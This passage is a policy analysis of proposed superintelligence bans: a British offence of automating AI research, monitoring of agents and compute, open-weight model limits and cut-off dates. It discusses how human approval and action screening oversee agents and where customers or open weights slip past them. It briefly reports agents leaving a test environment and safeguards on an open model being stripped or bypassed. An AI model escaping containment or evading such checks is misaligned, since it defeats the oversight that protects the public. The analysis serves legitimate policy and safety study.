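Taking away the agent's tools might work, because a model with no command line or network connection can't break into anything by itself. That depends on whether the "AI system" is the weights alone or the whole product. The bill leaves this open, but it lets inspectors demand access to a system's "interfaces, tools and technical functionality", which suggests that the drafters meant the whole product. If so, a company that connected an old chat model to a set of hacking tools would commit an offence even if it left the weights unchanged, because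 it would be materially improving the system's skill.

### The offence of automating AI research

Section 6 of the bill covers "precursor accelerants", research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary would have to list automated AI research and development as one of them. The bill defines this as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to do AI research to a substantial extent. Such research includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data, running experiments from start to finish and designing AI chips.

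A system acts with material autonomy only if two conditions both hold:

- It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
- No person specified or approved these in advance of "each material stage of direction or design".

(The definition refers to the wrong subsection, another slip for Parliament to correct.)

Section 14 makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities that fit this description, and section 18 sets the same penalties as for building a superintelligence, up to life in prison. The bill also treats anyone who takes part, such as an engineer, as guilty unless they can show that they did not intend to join in, could not reasonably have known about the activities, and took every reasonable step to avoid them.

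The American bill would ban systems that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, even if the owner of such a model used it only to answer questions about cooking. The British offence prohibits one way of using the model but allows it to stay in service, so it is much less restrictive for existing products.

The British wording has a scope problem because it sets no minimum size or danger for the research. The bill's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a spam filter that learns from its mistakes, so an agent that designs and trains a better spam filter overnight, with nobody approving the design, counts as automated AI research. A defence lawyer would answer that an accelerant must make superintelligence significantly more likely, which no spam filter does. That answer would probably succeed, but a student facing a possible life sentence would want the statute to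 exclude such research explicitly. Drafters could do this by exempting research on models below a compute threshold.

### Which of Anthropic's work would be an offence

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, according to a securities filing described by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer's daily contribution was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that in August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it.

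Most of Anthropic's work takes place in the United States, where the British bill wouldn't apply. But suppose the company did all of it in London.

| What happens | Offence under section 14? |
|---|---|
| A researcher specifies an experiment and Claude writes the code | No |
| Claude proposes ten experiments, a researcher approves three of them with their designs, and Claude runs those | No |
| Claude finishes the three, then regularly designs and starts others overnight | Probably |
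| A researcher approves a goal and leaves the method to Claude | Unclear |
| Claude rewrites the company's billing software with no supervision | No, because it isn't AI research |

The 90% figure is almost irrelevant to the offence, because it measures who wrote the code and the offence depends on who decided what the code should do. A company could break the law even if Claude wrote only a tenth of its code, and could comply even if Claude wrote every line, as long as people approved the designs first.

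The 26% figure matters more. Wheatley explains that AI "leads" when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction to take the research. That meets the first condition almost by definition, so whether the work is an offence depends on whether a person approved those decisions beforehand. Anthropic states that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any of the work, but the bill sets a lower bar with the word "material". The company describes the human role as high-level supervision. If that means watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, it isn't approval in advance, and some of the 26% would be an offence, though the published figures don't show how much.

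Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. A beginner fixes a fault that somebody else has described, a more experienced person gets a goal and designs the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. The bill would not restrict the beginner's work, but it would require a person's approval before Claude chose which problems to work on.

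The middle level is the hard case because the first condition covers "methods" as well as objectives. In a June 2026 study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. A prosecutor could argue that Claude therefore influences the methods, and that approving the goal doesn't approve the methods. The company would reply that approval is required before each stage of "direction or design", which leaves ordinary choices about execution to the agent. The company's argument is stronger, since otherwise a person would have to approve nearly every line.

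The staff time needed to comply with the rule depends on how much work counts as one "material stage". Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If each agent needed approval every four hours, people would have to make 180,000 decisions a day. At ten minutes each, that would take 3,750 people working eight-hour shifts. If the agents instead worked in teams of 100, and each team needed an hour of a researcher's time once a day, 38 people would be enough. Approving each agent every four hours would stop the work, while reviewing each team daily would barely slow it, so ministers would need to define a stage before anyone could comply.

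Even the lighter version adds to the work of human review, which already slows development. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by the second quarter, when engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before. Tired reviewers approve changes they don't understand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the team behind Anthropic's programming agent, nobody keeps a complete picture of its code in their head. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

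Section 6 wouldn't exclude perfunctory approvals, because it requires approval by "a natural person" but doesn't require that person to understand the plan. Section 5 expressly discounts involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". If the drafters added the same exclusion to Section 6, such approvals would no longer satisfy it.

### Proving that nobody approved

The absence of approval would be part of the offence, so the prosecutor would have to prove that nobody had approved the stage. The bill lets inspectors enter a company's premises and read its records if ministers reasonably suspect the offence, but it doesn't require companies to record who approved what. A company that kept poor records would therefore be harder to convict than one that kept good records. Requiring a signed entry for each approved stage, and making it an offence to run the stage without one, would fix this with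 little extra work.

Voluntary checks are a poor substitute for inspections backed by law, because they depend on the company's invitation. Anthropic invited METR to study how far AI was speeding up its research, and Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers. That is a reasonable business concern, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the conclusions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed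 evaluators from several organisations and give them access like that of its own risk staff.

A bill that covers only work done substantially in Britain would also cover less research as agents become more autonomous. A researcher in London who starts an agent on American servers does very little of the work in Britain, and the British share shrinks the longer the agent can work alone. The most autonomous research would therefore be the easiest to move outside the jurisdiction of British courts. A treaty would avoid this, or Parliament could extend the bill to any work started by someone in Britain.

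### Whether to forbid it at all

Anthropic's leaders accept the aim of the offence. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds its own successors. They differ from ControlAI on what oversight requires. Britain has no AI-specific statute, but the House of Lords Library cites guidance to existing regulators that being able to intervene in an autonomous system and interrupt it is vital. A company can satisfy that guidance with a stop button and somebody watching, whereas ControlAI would require a person to approve the work before it begins.

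Prior approval makes more sense for research than for most other work. An owner can apologise if an agent sends a foolish email, but if its overnight experiments produce a much more capable model, the owner can't undo the discovery and may not understand it. Choosing a research direction also takes judgement that models still lack. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. A rule that keeps people in charge of research direction would therefore burden Anthropic less in 2026 than after another year or two of progress, when the company would be most tempted to drop it.

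The offence would also stop autonomous work on safety. According to Reuters, safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, but 12% of the computing power used for research carried out by AI itself. The bill has no exemption for safety, and its list of restricted research includes devising evaluation methods for AI systems. Supporters can argue that the other 88% matters more, and that a safety team can get its plans approved like any other team. An exemption would be easy to abuse, since a method for making a model more reliable usually also makes it more useful.

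### Shopping assistants and other consumer agents

On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. The agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through any accounts the user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026).

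Neither product does AI research in normal use, so sections 6 and 14 wouldn't apply to them. A user who told an agent to train a model and keep improving it without asking for approval could in theory commit the offence, though a $20 subscription wouldn't buy enough computing power to cause concern.

Section 5 is more awkward. Any agent that can buy things with a connected card arguably has the bill's skill of acquiring financial resources. The agent still counts as independent when the user supplies its "resources" and "access". Having the skill isn't an offence, so Dots could stay on sale as launched. But a team in Britain that set out to make such an agent materially better at handling money would risk prosecution under the bill's most serious offence. ControlAI probably didn't intend life sentences for people who improve shopping assistants. A spending threshold in the definition would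 exempt them.

Emergency directions fit consumer agents better. They let the Home Secretary tell a company to "cease or modify a specified activity", so ministers could order a provider to stop an agent from making payments without restricting the chat service.

Ordinary regulators could set milder limits, such as a cap on spending or a confirmation before each purchase. Approval is less of a burden here than in a laboratory, since millions of users would each approve a few decisions about their own affairs. They could also check the results, for example by noticing a strange charge on a bank statement. But an agent that asks permission for everything is not much better than doing the shopping oneself, and people who see twenty requests a day will soon approve them all.

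### Rebuilding the scaffolding

A programmer can write a basic agent in an afternoon. The program sends the model a goal, runs whatever command the model returns, sends back the result, and repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. If a law stopped OpenAI from selling agents but let it sell access to the same model, customers would build their own. Critics conclude that such a ban would only remove the company's own agents from the market.

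A home-made agent has to send a request to the provider for every step. The provider can see when hundreds of requests arrive too quickly for anyone to read the answers, and can slow the account down, ask who the customer is or refuse to continue. Anthropic's internal platform suggests that software can inspect agents' work on a large scale. Reuters reports that the company screens every action before an agent carries it out. The screening covered more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day.

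Anthropic controls the computers on which its own agents act, so it can stop their commands before they run. But when a customer's program runs a command, Anthropic can only decline to write the next one. The blocking rate also does not measure how many harmful actions the screen missed. Someone also has to notice the warning signs in time, which OpenAI failed to do when its agents left a test environment in July 2026.

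A determined customer can also use one company's model to plan and another's to carry out the plan, so that neither provider sees both. Providers could share their records, but that would disclose confidential information from hospitals and law firms to other companies, and some of these customers have contracts that forbid the provider to keep their requests. A rule requiring providers to monitor everyone would have to override those contracts or exempt the customers who hold them, and criminals could apply for the same exemption.

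Running many agents is harder than building scaffolding for them. Someone with a laptop and an ordinary account can run one agent, or perhaps twenty, but running 30,000 at once takes a great deal of hosted computing, which appears on the provider's bills. The British bill would add a second check by requiring the cloud companies it regulates to keep a register of who uses their AI chips and, as far as they know, for what purpose. Any supplier that suspected a customer of automating AI research would have to report it. Limits on the number of copies and on total compute should therefore remain fairly effective when users build their own scaffolding, even if limits on tools and hours don't. Limits on copies and compute would not stop an owner from improving each copy through post-training, so a ban would need to limit post-training as well.

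This monitoring does not work on models that people run on their own machines. In August, The Daily AI Digest reported that Meta was returning to open-weight models and that Mark Zuckerberg had described this as a way to give everyone an "exceptionally capable personal agent". Anyone who downloads such a model can connect it to any tool and run it for as long as they like, and no provider can block its actions.

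## Dealing with open-weight models that cannot be recalled

A provider can shut down a hosted model, but it cannot recall published weights from everyone who has copied them, and a single surviving copy is enough to make more. A later ban therefore cannot push available AI below the level of the strongest open-weight model already released. A ban can still make that model slower, more expensive and legally riskier to use, and it can try to prevent the release of better ones.

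### The strongest released models and how far they trail

Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), anyone can now run the model independently of the company.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and hosted models with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the hosted ones with 368. Raschka calculates an open model's lag as the time since a hosted model first reached its score. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better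 open model. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December with a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached about six months earlier.

Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about four months on both Epoch AI's general index and METR's time horizons. The best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores where the best hosted models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that laboratories keep to themselves.

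On some tasks, open-weight models hardly lag behind closed ones. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4. But it came only 13th among all models on Agent Arena, which ranks agents by how well they do in real users' sessions.

Open-weight models are good enough to replace paid products for much ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that almost nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Open-weight models are also good enough to do harm. In an Epoch AI experiment described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 built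 working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

A released model's safeguards give little protection. A provider's filters don't come with the weights, and anyone with a copy can remove the refusals the developer trained into it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude's. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, though they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

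Nobody knows how many copies of open-weight models exist. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads, but automated systems download the same file repeatedly, and anyone can copy a downloaded file without leaving a record. Usage is a better guide to how widespread the models are. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models, and its customers can easily switch between them to save money, so its figures probably overstate the open share of the whole market. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones.

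### The hardware needed to run a copy

How much a ban can control a copy of a model depends largely on the machine that runs it. Developers often compress weights to 4 bits (half a byte) each, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A trillion weights then take up 500 GB, which fits on seven H100s with 80 GB of fast memory each. In practice the owner would use a standard server with eight, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. MIRI estimated in 2025 that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so eight would cost about $250,000.

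Under the MIRI draft, anyone may keep up to sixteen H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose that number because very few individuals own more, and because an illegally large training run on so few chips would take years. Two eight-chip servers in one building would stay within the limit, but a third would exceed it. Chips spread over several buildings still count as one cluster if the owner links them to do one job.

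| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | H100s needed (80 GB each) | H200s needed (141 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 7 | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 18 | 10 |

Running the strongest open model on H100s takes slightly more hardware than the draft allows without monitoring. But the draft measures hardware in operations per second, and Nvidia's H200 is no faster than the H100 by that measure, although it has much more memory. Ten H200s therefore count as ten H100-equivalents and can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, though the real files are somewhat larger than the arithmetic suggests. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) gives about 1.56 TB for Kimi K3, a model of the same size, so twelve H200s would be a safer minimum.

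Scher and colleagues say that memory matters less than speed, which is reasonable for a rule about training. But a very large model can't run at all without enough memory. With enough ordinary memory, even a server with no AI chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro slowly. The model uses about 104 billion weights for each token, or 52 GB at 4 bits per weight. A large server can read roughly 500 GB a second from memory, so it could produce ten tokens a second at best. That is tolerable for one patient person but too slow for a company with a thousand employees.

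Running the model well costs far more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, and *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) estimates that these would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw 45 kilowatts. 爱范儿 points out that most people who ran "DeepSeek" at home in 2025 used small distilled versions that fit on a single desktop computer, and that Moonshot released no such versions of K3.

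The minimum level of AI therefore depends on the owner's hardware. According to Mozilla, in September the best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below. A government or large company can run the strongest released model, while a person with one good graphics card can run only a much weaker one.

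### What a ban can still do

Stopping new open-weight releases is the most useful measure, because it keeps the capability available to everyone at its current level and requires the cooperation of only a few companies. This needs a separate rule, because under a training cap alone a developer could still lawfully publish the weights of a finished model. A ban could cover publication by counting open-sourcing as deployment, as Senator Hawley's bill does. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published the weights about eleven days later, so a regulator would sometimes have time to act between launch and release. The rule would not bring back older models or stop a thief from publishing the weights of a hosted model. Developers might also release weights early to get ahead of a deadline.

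Barring commercial hosting would take the strongest open models away from most of their users, who rent access because they can't afford the hardware. In *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, 张 (2026) counts six overseas inference platforms that supported Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. Cloutier and colleagues report that one of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

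Companies that host open-weight models have offices, bank accounts and lawyers, so they would probably obey a ban. The British bill, for example, would let the Home Secretary give an emergency direction to a company that runs such a model. But a customer could still rent bare chips and load the weights without telling the cloud company, or use a host in a country that hasn't joined the ban. Organisations with their own chips would be unaffected.

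Removing files from public repositories would mainly make the models less convenient to get. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face gives short commands for downloading and running the model. Without such a page, an ordinary programmer would have to find a copy and check that nobody had tampered with it. A determined person would manage, since a 1.56 TB file takes about three and a half hours to download over a gigabit connection and fits on one drive. In 2023, Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted it for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but people kept sharing the model and building on it. A repository can block files that match a known digital fingerprint, but compressing the weights slightly differently changes the fingerprint.

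Tracking chips can constrain people who already have a copy of a model, because they need hardware to run it. Drafters could close the H200 gap by counting memory as well as speed. For example, a limit of 500 GB of fast memory per cluster would cover any set of AI chips that could hold a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight. It would also bring many more university laboratories and small companies under inspection, and officials would have to lower it whenever a smaller model caught up. The director-general's emergency powers in the MIRI draft also cover the size limit for unmonitored clusters. Chips already sold would be the hardest to track, because inspectors would have to find clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard.

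**Forbidding further training** matters because a released model can be trained into a better one. According to 问舟, Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 after a large amount of reinforcement learning. That training raised K3's result from 0.9% to 5.1% on Agent Arena, which scores models by how much they improve on the average. The MIRI limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would apply to anyone repeating this, but sixteen H100s could in principle reach the limit in about ten weeks at their full rated speed, or five months at half that speed, without an inspector ever seeing them.

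Memory is again the tighter limit for a small cluster. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* explains that training a model of K3's size involves tens of terabytes of data, because the chips must hold the weights, the corrections to them, and much else. Sixteen H100s hold about 1.3 TB, so their owner could train a small add-on to the weights or a smaller model, but could hardly retrain all of K3. A ban on further training would therefore stop most large gains, which need monitored clusters, but small changes, including the removal of safeguards, would continue.

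Two of the proposals would go further and ban possessing a copy. Andrea Miotti's 2023 treaty draft would cover DeepSeek-V3 and every stronger open model, and the precursor traits in the Sanders-Casar bill might cover a small chat model on a student's laptop. Universities and listed companies would delete their copies, but criminals already breaking other laws would have little reason to, and the police would have no practical way to search every hard drive.

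### Whether to withdraw hosted models that are weaker than open ones

Withdrawing a hosted model adds little safety if a downloadable model is as capable, because anyone who wants to do harm can use the downloadable one. On Raschka's figures, this applies to practically every hosted model released before September 2026, including Claude Fable 5, which the US government forced off the market in June. Amazon's researchers had reported the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, and by December Amazon had released an open-weight model with about the same general score.

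Withdrawing a hosted model could even make matters worse. The hosting company can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts, but if it has to shut down a model that is already less capable than open ones, some of its customers will move to copies that nobody supervises. This is a good reason to leave hosted models in service if they are no more capable than the open ones.

Supporters of withdrawal can reply that a government would still greatly reduce the amount of AI work anyone could do if it withdrew hosted models, barred commercial hosting of open ones and monitored large clusters. Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion weights at a time, so at about two operations per weight it needs roughly 1.1×10^11 operations per token. Sixteen H100s working at a tenth of their rated speed would produce about 14,000 tokens a second, enough for nearly 300 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. Anthropic,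 by comparison, runs about 30,000 agents on its main internal platform.

This reply is strong if the worry is that AI will automate AI research, which takes thousands of agents and many chips. It doesn't help much against crimes that need only one capable agent for an afternoon, such as the Firefox attacks. It also supports withdrawing closed models only if commercial hosts stop selling equally good open ones, since customers could otherwise switch to those.

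Another reply is that companies find open models harder to use without the updates, security certificates and technical support that a hosted provider supplies. Mozilla found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers most often named infrastructure costs, security and compliance, and maintenance as their difficulties. Withdrawal would therefore reduce use, but mostly among hospitals, banks and other organisations that need assurances, and less among criminals, who don't need them.

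The best reason to withdraw some models is that their weights give the owner a head start on training something stronger. But a company that had to delete its weights could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and start from that, so deletion would set it back by about three months of progress in general ability, or six to seven months in hacking. If the deleted model was a hosted one no better than Kimi, the company would lose almost nothing except its familiarity with its own model.

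A drafter could set the threshold for withdrawing hosted models at the level of the best open model and revise it after each major release. Each dangerous skill would need its own threshold, because a hosted model that is no better than Kimi at general work may still be far better at hacking than anything people can download.

The argument depends on the released models being safe enough to tolerate. Scher and colleagues say that if an AI already exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control inference as well as training. Governments could switch off a hosted model, but to control an open-weight one they would have to monitor every machine large enough to run it, and Scher and colleagues' draft deliberately leaves small machines unregulated.

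### Why the minimum depends on China

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so a ban without China would not stop openly available models from improving. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Judging by Raschka's figures, the lead is now about three months. If American law froze hosted models at the level of December 2026 and Chinese releases kept arriving two to six months behind, as many flagship open models have since 2024, an open model would match Claude Fable 5.2 by about the middle of 2027. After that, foreign competitors could release free models better than any that American companies were allowed to sell.

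Chinese progress might slow if the American companies stopped improving their models. Leahy and Alfour argue that China has used public access to American models to distil its own versions, and models that no longer improved would be less useful for this each year. Chips are another constraint on China. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

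An American ban on open releases alone would achieve little. Leahy and Alfour might support one even before other countries joined, because they count open-source releases among the ways American companies give strategic assets to their country's opponents. But Amazon's model trails Moonshot's by about three months, so removing it would not lower the minimum. The industry would also fight such a ban. 张 counted 133 signatories by late July to a letter against early restrictions on open weights, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, though not Anthropic. Mozilla, which favours open models, reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

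Beijing could act much faster. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping encouraged openness but also called for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government hasn't resolved the tension between these aims.

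That month, Chinese officials discussed limits on foreign access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) adds that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. The aim was to protect Chinese technology, but a ban on exporting weights would slow the rise of the minimum abroad just as well as a safety rule would. Moonshot nevertheless released K3 later in July and K3.1 Pro in November.

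China would lose some benefits if it stopped releasing open-weight models. Webster explains that open releases bring Chinese companies attention, goodwill and investment, and that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many customers themselves. The United States has chips, so it could offer access to monitored ones in return for an end to releases. The MIRI draft already includes part of this bargain, because only its members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

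*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Using one term for both would make a treaty harder to write, because a ban on superintelligence that leaves chat models in use has to distinguish between them.

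Moonshot published the weights of K3 on 27 July and those of K3.1 Pro 100 days later, on 4 November. If treaty negotiations take that long, another model can spread beyond the reach of any treaty before they end.

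## Choosing a cut-off date: how developers respond

A ban that exempts models existing on a certain date gives developers a reason to finish models by then. How hard they try depends on how much the exemption is worth to them. The European Union's two-year grace period covers only general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late, so it evidently didn't think the extra time was worth hurrying for. An exemption from a superintelligence ban would be worth far more. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, a company five days short of completing a flagship model could not lawfully complete it, and might never be able to sell one as good.

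### Finishing before the deadline

The British bill leaves three months between Royal Assent and the day it comes into force, and a company that already has the chips could train a new flagship model in that time. At half its rated speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 4×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is nearly as much as xAI used to train Grok 4 and about 400 times the MIRI cap. A company short of chips could take some from its experiments or serve its customers more slowly for a while.

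The deadline would also change what companies train. Today a developer wants a model that is good value to run. If it could never pretrain another model, but could keep adding tools and letting the model reason for longer, it would do better to train the largest model it could finish in time, even if it was unwieldy, and work out how to use it afterwards. Companies would probably postpone safety tests, because they could still test a model after the deadline but couldn't train it.

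American gun makers faced a similar deadline in 1994, when Congress banned a class of semi-automatic weapons but exempted those that people already lawfully owned. The Senate had approved the ban ten months before President Clinton signed it, so manufacturers had warning. Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper, criminologists who evaluated the law for the Justice Department's research institute, found that makers of the main banned types produced about 204,000 guns in 1994, up from an average of 91,000 a year from 1989 to 1993. Prices rose by about half before the ban and then fell back, presumably because many exempt guns had reached the market. The law also exempted existing ammunition magazines that held more than ten rounds, and importers brought in at least 4.7 million older foreign ones by 2000.

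A cut-off date for AI models would create the same incentive to hurry and the same problem with imports, since the ban would have to specify whether a model trained abroad qualifies and who will check its age. The extra 113,000 guns added less than a tenth to the roughly 1.5 million such weapons that Americans already owned, but a developer needs to finish only one copy of a model. A rush before an AI ban would therefore matter because of how capable the last models were. If a single company finished a much stronger model in time, it would undo most of what the date was meant to achieve.

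### Publishing early or keeping a model in-house

A developer that expects a ban on open-weight releases can publish its weights before the ban starts. Doing so gives away a product it could have sold, so the three companies with the strongest hosted models probably wouldn't do it. A company whose business already relies on open releases would lose much less. Moonshot, which published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights eleven days after launch, could presumably have done it in one. A rule against publication therefore needs to take effect on the day it is announced, or companies will use the interval to release whatever they have. An immediate start matters more for publication than for training, because a government can still withdraw a model that a company trained in a hurry, but not one whose weights are already public.

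The opposite response is to keep a strong model inside the company. A rule that covers only public deployment encourages this, and so does the risk of an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release. An in-house model brings in no subscription revenue, but it can write the company's code and do part of its research, and outsiders may not know that it exists. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists controls on internal deployment and training among the gaps in the UK's rules.

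### The data-centre moratorium and the shift to algorithms

Before proposing to ban superintelligence, Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. The moratorium would begin on the day of enactment, after which no construction or upgrading of AI data centres could "commence or proceed". The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and also sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

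The word "proceed" means that construction already under way would have to stop, so a company gains nothing by breaking ground the week before the moratorium starts. It gains a great deal by finishing, since sites already in operation could keep running. The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that set up federal review of AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers, protected the communities around data centres, and expressly ended the moratorium. That could easily take years, and the owners of finished sites would face no new American competitors in the meantime.

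Leahy and Alfour, writing for ControlAI, oppose the moratorium although they want superintelligence banned. They argue that data centres are only one of the means by which companies are pursuing superintelligence. If companies can't build more, they say, the money and talent will go into better algorithms, which will let existing data centres run increasingly powerful models. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, estimates that it may have cost around $43,000 to develop and that an equivalent now costs about $73 to train.

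The cost has fallen almost 600-fold in the seven years since GPT-2 came out in 2019. This is less alarming than it looks, because it works out to about 2.5-fold a year, and some of the fall came from cheaper and faster chips, which a moratorium on upgrades would hold back. Companies are also limited in how much effort they can redirect. Testing a new algorithm takes chips, and companies already hire nearly every good researcher they can find, so doubling the research budget wouldn't double the rate of discovery. Leahy and Alfour are right about the direction of the shift but don't estimate its size. A moratorium would more likely slow progress than lead to the same progress by another route.

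Their other objection is that companies would build abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates. To prevent this, the bill would require the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to the three that would end the moratorium. No country has such laws, so this would stop nearly all exports of American AI chips, including to allies. The ban would not cover data centres that American companies already run overseas, and a company could still send its model weights and staff to them.

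Developers can move their chips abroad most easily when one country acts alone. Roll Call reports that Representative Casar told reporters some people, including in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The MIRI draft has the strongest safeguard against this, because countries outside the agreement could not own or operate the chips. But a treaty takes longer to negotiate than a national law takes to pass, so companies would have more time to move their chips to a friendlier country.

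### Whether an unreleased model "exists"

The leading laboratories have trained models that the public has never used. Drafters can count a model as existing once a company has trained it, or only once the company has released it, and either choice gives companies a bad incentive.

If the law exempts only released models, companies will release what they have before the cut-off date, whether or not it is ready. Anthropic has lately held back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and under a release rule it would lose those models because it had been careful. Exempting all trained models would remove the pressure to release early, but it would also protect the strongest and least tested systems, possibly including some the government doesn't know exist.

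The MIRI draft takes the second course, perhaps unintentionally. Scher and colleagues apply their post-training limit to any AI "created before this Agreement entered into force", which includes unreleased models and seems to include unfinished ones. Suppose a company is 60% of the way through a training run of 10^26 FLOP when the agreement begins. It would have to stop the run, but the weights saved the night before are already a working model, though weaker than planned. The company could keep them and, with the inspectors' approval, add up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. Each day of training before the deadline would therefore improve the exempt model, so companies would have a reason to start runs they knew they couldn't finish.

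The draft also leaves a gap in monitoring after it takes effect, because states would have 120 days to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. Until then, inspectors would struggle to tell whether a company finished a model just before the agreement took effect or trained it illegally soon after. In 120 days, 100,000 H100s can perform about 5×10^26 FLOP, enough to train another Grok 4.

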